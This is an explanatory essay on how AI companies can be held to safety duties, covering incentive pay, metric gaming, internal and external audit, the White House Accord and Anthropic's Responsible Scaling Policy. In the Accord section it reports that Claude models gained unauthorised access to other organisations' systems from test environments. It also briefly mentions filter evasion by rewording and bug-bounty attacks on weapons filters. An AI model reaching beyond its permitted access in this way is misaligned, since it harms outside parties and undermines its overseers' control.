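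About 15 months later Microsoft changed the reviews again, but reports conflict on what changed. People Matters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Microsoft had dropped its diversity requirement and kept only security as a required priority. Digitpatrox, reposting an article from The Verge, reported that Microsoft had removed both requirements. Telecom Live's *Microsoft quietly make big changes to its employee performance reviews* adds that employees no longer had to answer set questions about what they had done for diversity or security. Both versions could be partly right if security remained a required goal but no longer had its own questions.

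Nadella (2026), in *Updates in two of our core priorities*, still named security as one of the company's priorities and announced a new head of security who would report to him. But if the Verge's account is correct, a rule that affected every employee's pay lasted little more than a year, and outsiders learned of its end from leaks. Performance plans are easy to change, which helps companies fix bad ones, but the worry is that they can drop good ones just as easily.

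The policy's effect is also hard to judge. Accountants and cloud engineers both had to write about security, although accountants could do little about it. Microsoft hasn't published figures that separate the effect of the reviews from the effect of all those engineers.

### What AI companies pay their executives for

Explicit links between executive pay and AI safety are hard to find. According to their 2025 filings, Nvidia tied its executives' performance pay to revenue, operating income and shareholder return, and Alphabet tied Sundar Pichai's performance shares to its shareholder return relative to other large companies. None of these measures concerns AI safety, except indirectly, because a disaster would hurt the share price.

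Anthropic has a stronger general duty. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share offering, explains that the company is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The way Anthropic chooses directors, which the next section covers, may give that purpose some protection. But the purpose isn't tied to any measure or sum of money, so a research manager can't use it to work out what a rushed test would cost them.

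Once a company is listed, employees who own stock have a precise daily measure of its market value. Delaying a model for more testing may lower the share price the same day, while the benefit of that testing may never be visible. On the incentive view, a listed company therefore needs an explicit reward for safety even more than it did before listing.

### Why a poor measure gets little effort

Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 model, the source of the earlier point about teachers and test scores, lets us calculate how much a poor measure matters. Suppose an engineer divides effort between release speed and safety. The company can't see the effort, but it sees a score for each task, which is effort plus luck. It pays a salary plus a rate for each point scored. The engineer dislikes risk, so if luck moves a score a lot, the company has to pay extra for the engineer to accept a bonus based on it.

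The pay rates that leave the company and the engineer best off, taken together, are:

**b = (I + rCS)⁻¹B**

- **b** is the pair of pay rates, one for speed and one for safety.
- **B** is the pair of marginal benefits, meaning what one more unit of effort on each task is worth to the company.
- **r** is the engineer's risk aversion.
- **S** contains the variances of the two scores, which measure how much luck moves them.
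- **C** is the matrix of second derivatives of the cost of effort. Its diagonal shows how fast each task becomes more tiring, and its other entries show how much work on one task adds to the strain of the other.
- **I** is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1.

The engineer then works on each task until a little more effort would add less in pay than it costs. If the cost of effort is quadratic, the effort levels are C⁻¹b.

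Take r = 1 and B = (1, 1), so that safety and speed are worth the same to the company. Let C have 1s on the diagonal and 0.3 elsewhere, so that time spent on one task makes the other somewhat harder. The results depend on how well the company can measure each task:

| Variance of speed score | Variance of safety score | Pay rate for speed | Pay rate for safety | Effort on speed | Effort on safety |
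|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.12 |

In the last row, the company still values safety as much as speed but gets about a sixth as much of it, even though nobody has behaved badly. The safety score is so noisy that a large bonus for it would mostly reward luck, so the company offers a small one, and the engineer sensibly puts less effort into safety.

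The rate for speed also falls, from 0.88 to 0.73, although speed is as easy to measure as before. In the model, a strong reward for speed pulls effort away from safety, so a company that can't measure safety well should weaken the reward for speed.

In November 2026 Microsoft's cloud division, Azure, announced in a memo that it would give larger share awards to its best performers and deal more firmly with people who fall short. Business Today's *Bigger rewards, tougher reviews* quotes the memo, which calls for "a meaningful step-change in impact" and cites intense competition in AI. If managers can see the impact of a launch more easily than the impact of a careful test, higher stakes will encourage staff to put launches ahead of testing.

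In the model, effort on safety rises from 0.12 to 0.44 when the variance of the safety score falls from 2 to 0.5, so spending money on more precise measures of safety can pay off well. The numbers are invented, and the engineer in the model works only for pay. Many real engineers care about safety and would put in more than 0.12 without any bonus.

### Gaming the measure, and measuring the wrong thing

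People can also improve a score without doing the work. Bevan and Hood collected examples from the English health service, where waits had fallen so quickly. Auditors found that nine hospital trusts had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some patients waited in ambulances outside emergency departments because the four-hour clock started only when they came in.

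In the worst case, an eye clinic had a target for seeing new patients but none for follow-up appointments, so it met the target by delaying and cancelling follow-ups. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, though that figure is probably an underestimate.

This is consistent with Propper and colleagues, who looked for harm across the whole system and found none, because a target can do good on average and still do serious damage where nobody is measuring. That is not very reassuring for AI safety, where the damage people worry about most is rare and severe. A company that paid its staff for a model's score on a known list of dangerous requests might get a model that refuses every request on the list but helps when the same request is worded differently.

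A safety target can mislead even when nobody cheats. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. Workers restarting a unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, and the instruments that should have warned them didn't work properly. The US Chemical Safety Board's 2007 report found that the refinery's bonus scheme included safety but gave costs much more weight. The safety part was based on injury rates, which mostly reflect common accidents such as falls and cuts. In 2004 the refinery had recorded the lowest injury rate in its history.

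The injury figures did measure one kind of safety, but they revealed very little about whether the alarms on a tower worked. Managers who watched the figures improve had some reason to believe that safety was going well, and a bonus made that mistaken belief more comfortable to hold.

### Mixed measures, audits and gates

Supporters of incentives can answer that these are arguments against bad measures. A better plan would use several measures, including warning signs that appear before a disaster. After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board recommended an industry standard for such signs, and in 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published one for counting leaks and similar events. An AI company could count the tests it finished before a launch, the known flaws it left open past their deadline, and the safeguards that failed when an outside team attacked them. A supervisor can then judge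 what the measures don't cover. But each measure then gets a smaller share of the bonus, and Microsoft's 10% was already small.

Another improvement is to audit the measures. Bevan and Hood recommended checking the data independently and making it harder to predict what the assessors would look at. The water authority's chlorine tests had both features, because the audit office itself chose which faults to rerun. Such an audit also makes a score less noisy if it removes careless errors, and in the model, less noise raised effort on safety.

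Even with both improvements, a bonus would still let people trade safety against other goals. If Nadella had scored zero for security in the year to June 2025, his overall bonus would have fallen from 127.4% of target to 113.4%, which is still above target because good financial results would have made up for the loss.

A gate is a pass-or-fail condition. The product can't launch, or nobody receives a launch bonus, until the system passes its safety test. The team gains nothing from speed unless the system is also safe enough, and the company no longer has to decide how many dollars a point of safety is worth. Gates suit AI safety better than bonuses do when a single failure could be catastrophic, because no amount of speed makes up for such a failure.

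To account for harms that emerge late, the company could hold back part of the bonus for several years and cancel it if the test turns out to have missed something serious. Microsoft can already reclaim executives' pay, but only after misconduct or a restatement of its accounts, so a security failure without misconduct wouldn't qualify.

However, a gate greatly increases the pressure to game the test. The four-hour limit in English hospitals was also a pass-or-fail line, and it caused the queues of ambulances. When a whole team's bonus depends on one result, everyone on the team has a reason to want an easier test or a generous reading of it. A gate's reliability therefore depends on the person who judges it, and that person shouldn't share in the launch bonus.

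Holmström and Milgrom's model supports giving safety work to a second person. The two tasks then no longer compete for one person's effort, and with a variance of 2, the effort on safety rises from 0.12 to 0.33.

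## The case for independent checks inside the organisation

On the independent-check view, a safety duty is only as reliable as the person who judges whether it has been met. People who report on their own work tend to report success. A few lie, but more often they give themselves credit for what they meant to do. A duty therefore binds only when someone who does not answer to the person responsible for it checks whether it has been met, and can take the finding to people with the power to act.

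Suppose the water authority's head of water quality asks a deputy to review the chlorine tests. The deputy depends on the head for a promotion and can guess which answer the head wants. Now suppose the audit office does the review instead, but can report only to the head of operations, who wants the pumps running. The auditors are independent, but the head of operations ignores their report.

Supporters of independent checks assume that people work more carefully when they expect someone to look. Benjamin Olken tested that assumption in *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), a study of more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Some villages, chosen at random, learned that government auditors were certain to examine their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. Engineers later took samples from the finished roads to estimate their actual cost. The share of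 spending that went missing was about eight percentage points lower in the villages that expected an audit.

Those auditors worked for a national agency, so village heads had no power over them. Safety tests are harder to audit than roads, though, because engineers broadly agree on how much gravel a road needs, while nobody has a comparable standard for a safe AI model.

### Three lines in a bank

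Banks organise their checks into three "lines". Suppose a trading desk is allowed to lose no more than $5 million in a day. The traders and their managers are the first line, because they take the risks and run the everyday controls, such as comparing each trade with the limit. The risk department is the second line. It sets the limit, watches the desk's positions and objects when they get too large. Internal audit is the third line. It examines whether the desk's figures are right, whether the limit makes sense, and whether the risk department objected when it should have, and it takes no part in trading or setting limits. The head of internal audit reports to a committee of the board, which normally also approves that person's appointment and removal.

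Internal audit is useful even when the risk department already checks the traders. The risk department set the traders' limit and deals with them every day, so it is badly placed to notice that the limit is wrong or that its own objections have become a formality.

At an AI company, the research and product teams take the risks, while a safety team sets the thresholds and often also runs the tests. Internal audit is the function most likely to be missing. In December 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* found little evidence that anyone independent checked how these companies governed themselves or whether they followed their own frontier safety frameworks. Outside testers mostly examined individual models.

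A bank can have all three lines of defence and still fail badly. Wells Fargo had them while its branch staff, under heavy pressure to sell, opened possibly millions of accounts without customers' permission. In 2017 the bank's independent directors reported that the risk officer for the branch network had answered to the head of that network. They also found that internal audit had reviewed the controls on sales misconduct and generally judged them effective, without trying to establish why the misconduct was so widespread.

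Supporters of independent checks can fairly say that the risk officer's reporting line broke their rule. The auditors' case is harder for them to explain, because the auditors could report to the board but answered too narrow a question when they did.

### What internal audit would do at an AI company

In the December 2025 paper's design, a chief audit executive plans the coming months' audits around the company's largest risks and submits the plan to the board for approval. The results also go directly to the board. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to give someone a job of this kind, but lets them choose who.

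The paper divides the work into three levels, which differ a good deal in cost:

| What the auditors examine | An example | How fast the finding goes out of date | Disruption to launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Whether its filters block requests for help with weapons, even from a determined attacker | Fast, because attackers find new tricks | High |
| The systems around the model | Whether the logs record everyone who opens the model's weights | More slowly | Medium |
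| Governance | Whether anyone can skip a release gate | Slowest | Low |

Audits of the model examine the danger most directly, but a model that refuses every bad request can still be stolen. Governance audits are cheap and need little knowledge of machine learning. An auditor could check when the safety tests finished for each of a company's last ten launches, when somebody approved the launch, and what evidence that person had seen. If three approvals came before the tests had finished, the auditor would have a serious finding to report to the board. A chief executive who had only seen a slide saying "safety testing complete" would also learn how long the testing took.

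Auditors can confirm from a company's policies that a rule exists, but they need logs, incident records and interviews to find out whether anyone follows it. Companies reasonably worry that each extra person who can see their most sensitive material increases the risk of theft. To reduce this risk, the paper suggests giving auditors different levels of access, having them work in secure rooms, and limiting how long they can view material.

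The same worry applies to staffing. A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. The most promising option, according to the paper, is a chief audit executive on the staff who brings in outside specialists, because employees can handle secrets that the company would not send to a contractor. However, employees depend on the company for their careers. If it pays them partly in shares, they have the same interest in a prompt launch as the engineers they audit.

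Audits are also hard to time. The paper cites an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss three of them. Auditing everything continuously would exhaust the teams being audited. The sensible compromise is to audit governance perhaps once a year and use automated checks for whatever changes weekly.

Jonas Schuett, among the first to argue for internal audit at these companies, noted that it is hard for auditors to stay independent inside a fast-moving company that its founders still run. No schedule can fix that difficulty. The case for internal audit also rests mainly on its record in other industries, which is mixed, as at Wells Fargo.

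### The White House Accord, layer by layer

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, six AI companies promised to adopt much of this design. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that Elon Musk signed for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the wording of the four layers. The White House added dates on December 3, 2026.

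| Layer | What each company agreed to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking | Announce a roadmap by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Make sure that the controls work and that problems get fixed | Form it by December 31, 2026 |
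| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by December 31, 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from all of the above and make sure that problems get fixed | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The clause on hacking responds to real incidents. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems from test environments, and that Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents.

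The best feature of the Accord is that the board committee hears directly from the people who run the controls and from both sets of checkers, so a bad finding does not have to pass through the chief executive first.

The internal team is a weaker part of the design. Under the Accord it checks the controls, but in the December statement, which CNA quotes, its job is to "monitor model safety", which is what the controls are for. A company could meet the deadline by renaming a team that already monitors its models, and then nobody inside the company would check that team. The Accord also makes the internal team responsible for getting problems fixed. Bank auditors usually avoid this because they would later have to judge their own repairs.

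By the six-part test, the duty to hire an auditor is fairly good, but the duty to undergo an audit is poor. It has no deadline, and its success criterion is that controls are "operating as intended", which lets each company decide what counts as success. If a company intends a filter to stop half of all dangerous requests and the filter stops half, the control passes. The minimum standards due in January are internal, so the companies write those as well. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor and no single method of testing. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards, which could fill the gap.

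The evidence goes to the board committee, and the Accord does not require anyone to publish it. It also sets no penalty for missing a date or failing an audit. A company that dislikes its auditor's report can hire a different auditor the following year.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the government task force that agreed the dates, according to Stan. The task force can at least call the companies back in February and ask what their auditors found. That makes it a forum in Bovens's sense, with embarrassment as its main sanction.

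The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* judges that the four commitments do not go much further than what leading companies had already promised. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had both recently said they would embed outside evaluators with employee-like access. That seems right about the content, but the Accord adds a shared timetable for six companies, which makes it easier to see when one falls behind.

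### Who can overrule the checkers at OpenAI

OpenAI already had a chain of review before the Accord, described in the April 2025 version of its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Staff write up what a new model can do and how well the safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of employees, studies those reports and advises whether the safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides whether to launch. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

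The chief executive can therefore overrule the advisory group, however good its advice, and the company's leaders also appoint its members. Under the framework's first version, from December 2023, leaders could decide without the group, so that it could not block a launch by delaying its advice. In a bank, this group would belong to the second line.

The board committee is a much stronger check. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, then sat on the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI but was only an observer on the board of the company itself. This distance from the business helps the committee stay independent, but it also makes the committee rely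 on others to learn what is happening there. An internal audit team that reported to the committee would help keep it informed.

Legal power over a chief executive may also be weaker in practice than it seems. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for a reversal, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats. The episode is imperfect evidence, because the dispute was not about a failed safety test and the board explained itself badly, but any future committee considering halting a major launch will remember it.

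### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's internal check is a trust with power over the board. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and have backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the authorised directors.

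The Trust cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to persuade the directors it had chosen to do so, or replace them with others who would. That might take weeks, whereas a company can launch a model in a day. Going through the board's safety and risk committee would be faster. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust elected both, so an internal auditor could take bad news to two directors who do not owe their seats to management.

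The Trust's directors have not always held a majority of the board's votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the board in early October 2026, before the company listed its shares. One of the Trust's four seats was vacant, so its directors had three of the six votes, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. If the board had split along those lines over a risky launch, Amodei would have made the decision.

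Seven of the founders hold the other large block of power, a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. They decide by majority how to vote, so four people can direct the whole block, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share disappears.

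Other people can also overrule the Trust, but outsiders cannot see exactly how because, as loops notes, the agreement that governs it is not public. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes an original design that let a supermajority of stockholders check the trustees. The required supermajority was to grow over time. Zvi Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

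These arrangements protect Anthropic well against impatient investors. Ordinary shareholders cannot vote out a board for delaying a model, and the founders say that they want to develop AI responsibly. The arrangements offer less protection against the founders. On the independent-check view, they are the owners who most need checking, since one of them is the chief executive and would normally decide whether to launch a model. KSL reports that Anthropic also used an exemption in the stock exchange's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, because the Trust has real influence over who runs the company but much less over judgments about whether a particular test was good enough.

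### Inspectors general and GAO

US federal agencies have had independent checks for decades. Congress created GAO in 1921 and put inspectors general in the major agencies through a 1978 law.

| | Inspector general | GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Inside one agency, under the general supervision of its head | Outside the agencies, working for Congress |
| What it may demand | The agency's records, and documents from outsiders by subpoena | Agencies' records, with a lawsuit as the last resort |
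| Who receives the findings | The agency's head and Congress | Congress, the agency and usually the public |
| Power over the agency | Recommends | Recommends |
| Who can remove the person in charge | At large agencies, the President, who must give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons | Congress, for causes such as neglect of duty, during a 15-year term |

An agency's head supervises its inspector general but generally may not stop an audit. The heads of a few departments, including Defense and the Treasury, may do so for sensitive matters such as national security, but they must explain their decision to Congress. If an inspector general reports an especially serious problem, the agency's head has seven days to pass the report to Congress. No AI company is known to give its auditors a comparable way to report problems to a body above both the chief executive and the board.

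Neither checker can order an agency to switch off an AI system. This is partly deliberate, because an auditor who ran the Pentagon's AI programme would soon be auditing their own decisions, and voters can't remove an auditor. Recommendations have force because Congress controls the money and can summon officials to explain themselves. Agencies must also tell Congress in writing what they are doing about each GAO recommendation. By GAO's count, they carry out roughly three quarters of its recommendations within four years. That is a respectable record, but a new training slide counts as much as a new safeguard, and difficult recommendations can go unfinished for a long time, as some of the Pentagon's AI tasks have.

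Inspectors general are less secure in practice than in law. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without the required notice. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate those who had sued. Inspectors general are therefore fairly independent of the agency heads they examine but much less so of the President. M-25-21 comes from the President's own budget office, so an inspector general who finds that an agency neglected the safeguards to adopt AI faster may be criticising something the White House wanted.

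The President cannot remove the head of GAO in the same way, but GAO has trouble getting information from the White House itself. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed GAO's lawsuit seeking records of Vice President Cheney's energy task force.

### Why outsiders may want a check of their own

Customers, insurers and the public can't see a company's internal audit, so even when it is excellent, they have only the company's word for it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem and argues that outsiders are right to be sceptical, because companies in other industries that assess themselves have a poor record. Publishing everything would not solve the problem, because some safety details ought to stay secret and most need an expert to interpret them. The paper proposes that outside experts get deep access to confidential material and publish conclusions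 that others can rely on.

These auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, its computer security and how it makes safety decisions. They could read governance records and interview staff. They would choose their own measures of success instead of accepting the company's, which would deal with the weakness in "operating as intended". Their findings would expire when the facts behind them changed, so a company could not advertise last year's audit of a model it had since altered.

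Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. They recommend this level as the minimum for all frontier AI. For the most advanced companies, they recommend moving soon to the next level, where auditors get more confidential access, rely less on the company's statements and examine its risks more broadly. Auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them in some important way only at the highest level, and nobody yet knows how to do such an audit. The Accord has no equivalent scale, so a company could meet the Accord's third layer with a narrow test of one model.

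Several people behind this proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would gain business from it. But the proposal also includes measures that would restrict auditors, such as waiting periods before anyone moves between an auditor and an AI company, and a body to police audit quality. The model for that body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron. In a single year, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work.

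There is good experimental evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors reported 7% of plants over the legal limit for particulates when the true figure was 59%. For a random group of plants, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had a second team recheck some of the readings. In the second year they added a bonus for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants polluted less.

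The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which change helped most. Smokestack emissions are also easier to measure than a model's behaviour. But under the Accord, each company chooses and pays its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat used to. The six companies could instead pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors.

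## The case for adjustable goals with public progress reports

Independent checkers need a standard to check against, but AI models and the ways they could cause harm change every few months. Supporters of adjustable goals argue that a fixed promise therefore soon goes out of date. Once the promise becomes impossible or pointless to keep, they expect the organisation to break it or quietly reinterpret it as something easier. They say the organisation should instead publish goals, report honestly on whether it met them, and explain every change.

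Suppose the water authority has promised to test its chlorine system on thirty simulated sensor faults. A year later, the supplier's new version also takes instructions from operators' emails, and a misread email is now the most likely cause of a disaster. If the duty is fixed, the head of water quality can run the same thirty tests, pass the system and fully comply without checking how it handles email. With an adjustable duty, the head publishes a new list of tests and the reasons for it, and anyone who thinks the list is too easy can object.

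The argument is that leaders who have announced a goal would be embarrassed to report missing it, so they find the staff and money to meet it. Employees who have read the goal can also ask their managers what happened to it.

### Anthropic's if-then promises, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It consisted mainly of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help somebody make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). According to the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fell behind. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the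 policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

In a post explaining version 3, Anthropic (2026) says these promises pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards, which include those filters, in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version.

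But the fixed rules worked less well over time. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to put frequency ahead of quality. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it also narrowed that level's security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model. The standard had previously made an explicit exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic said that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. That may be right, but weakening a standard just before meeting it looks bad whatever the reason.

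The thresholds were also hard to apply. Anthropic's models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

The higher safety levels were a bigger problem, because Anthropic had left them largely undefined and came to doubt that it could reach them alone. It cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic writes that it could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. The best argument for adjustable goals is that a company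 that has made an impossible promise, and can define its terms, will be tempted to define them so that they are easy to meet, and outsiders may never notice.

### What version 3 requires

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic amended it four times in the next five months:

| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clarified the threshold for automated AI research, and stated that Anthropic may pause development even when the policy doesn't require it |
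| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust a role in external review |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Redefined the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Revised the automated-research threshold again, and let Anthropic show fully unredacted risk reports to fewer staff |

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt against each danger whatever its competitors do. It separately lists safeguards that Anthropic thinks the whole industry should adopt, but says Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For AI that can automate research, Anthropic's own list includes keeping central records of all critical AI development and searching them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. The industry list is much more demanding. It says a developer should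 make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that its controls should restrict everyone, including the chief executive.

Anthropic's reason for the split is that if a careful company pauses alone, less careful ones may set the pace. It kept some promises that depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their safety or delay until it can.

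The promise to delay when far ahead is the closest thing left to the old promise to pause, but it will rarely apply. Leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart, as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei noted in an essay that Mathur describes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

The goals are in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic shares the full text with all full-time employees, the board and the Trust, and publishes a redacted version. It can change the goals, but promises to "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious just because it failed to reach them.

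Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's public models, and its riskier internal ones, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It sets out the evidence about each danger, the safeguards, the remaining risk, and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk. It must list changes to the Roadmap and any goals the company missed. If Anthropic finds between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

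The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report and decide whether development can go ahead. The board and the Trust normally only receive the decision, but they must approve the report themselves if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies already create. This exception is sensible because any company in a race could make that argument.

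The Responsible Scaling Officer also oversees the resources for the policy, interprets it, and receives reports of violations. Staff can make these reports anonymously and can send them to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer. If a report concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The board receives an update every quarter, and the company must protect whistleblowers from retaliation. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the results were good.

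To change the policy, the chief executive and the officer propose an amendment, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. Anthropic then has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect and publicly record what changed, but it doesn't have to give advance notice.

### The Roadmap's first eight months

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of former goals, gives the original wording of each goal and what became of it.

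| Goal | First target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | Achieved by April 2, and replaced by goals for two projects |
| List what an extremely secure research environment would need | May 15, 2026 | Moved on May 5 to September 30, then "broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype that proves which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Achieved |
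| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | April 1, 2026 | Achieved on March 29, with no follow-up goal |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | Recorded as achieved on July 8 |
| Build a better way to find holes in the weapons filters | January 1, 2027 | Achieved on October 6, 2026 |
| Check more systematically that the AI model Claude follows its "constitution" | October 1, 2026 | Retired on October 19, partly done |

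Anthropic has not marked any goal as missed. The closest case was its goal about Claude's constitution, a public document describing how the company wants the model to behave. Anthropic admitted that it had not tested its arguments about Claude's alignment as extensively as it intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the constitution because the checks found nothing that existing reviews hadn't already caught. Most companies would have been less candid about both. But Anthropic labeled the goal "retired" 18 days after its deadline, when "missed" would arguably have been more accurate.

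The delay to the secure research environment was a better use of flexibility. Anthropic announced it ten days before the deadline and explained that it wanted the same people to speed up a broader programme of security improvements, a reason readers could judge.

The goals differ widely, as the wording of three of them shows. For the weapons filters, Anthropic needed a method that "matches or exceeds the current collective abilities of all of our bug bounty participants", the outsiders it pays to find ways past the filters. For the constitution, it would "thoroughly red-team our alignment arguments", or try hard to prove them wrong. After writing the data report, it would "publish a new goal related to this or announce that we aren't doing so".

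| Part | Weapons filters | Constitution | Customer data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | None in the public text | None in the public text | None in the public text |
| Action | Clear | Clear for some tasks | Clear |
| Deadline | January 1, 2027 | October 1, 2026 | April 1, 2026, then six weeks |
| Success criterion | Strong: beat the outsiders | Mixed: nobody can measure "thoroughly" | Weak: any report will do, and so will either decision |
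| Evidence | Anthropic's summary of the results | Findings in its published reports | An announcement, but not the report |
| Consequence | None stated | None stated | None stated |

The filters goal worked well because progress could be measured against real competitors. Anthropic's automated system attempted the same eight questions as the bounty hunters on three generations of filters. It matched the best human submission in one of the 24 cases and beat it in the other 23. Anthropic judged the result itself, but an outsider who doubts it at least knows what evidence to request.

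Not knowing who owns the goals matters less, because the full text may name the owners and the Responsible Scaling Officer answers for the policy as a whole. The lack of consequences for missing a goal is harder to excuse. Anthropic must report the miss, but it isn't known to cut anyone's bonus or hold back a launch as a result.

Anthropic's October update gave deadlines of January 1, 2027, for central records of AI development and automated investigation of attacks, and July 1 for a long list of security improvements. Anthropic had also added two policy goals. One is a proposal on independent evaluators who work inside AI companies, due on December 15, 2026. The other, due a month later, is a proposal on how governments could control the pace of AI development, though Anthropic could also meet this goal by explaining why it chose not to publish one.

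### Outside reviewers and a moving threshold

Under the policy, an outside expert must review a Risk Report if it covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that a reader could not meaningfully assess its conclusions. The reviewer sees the report almost in full and publishes an opinion. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic.

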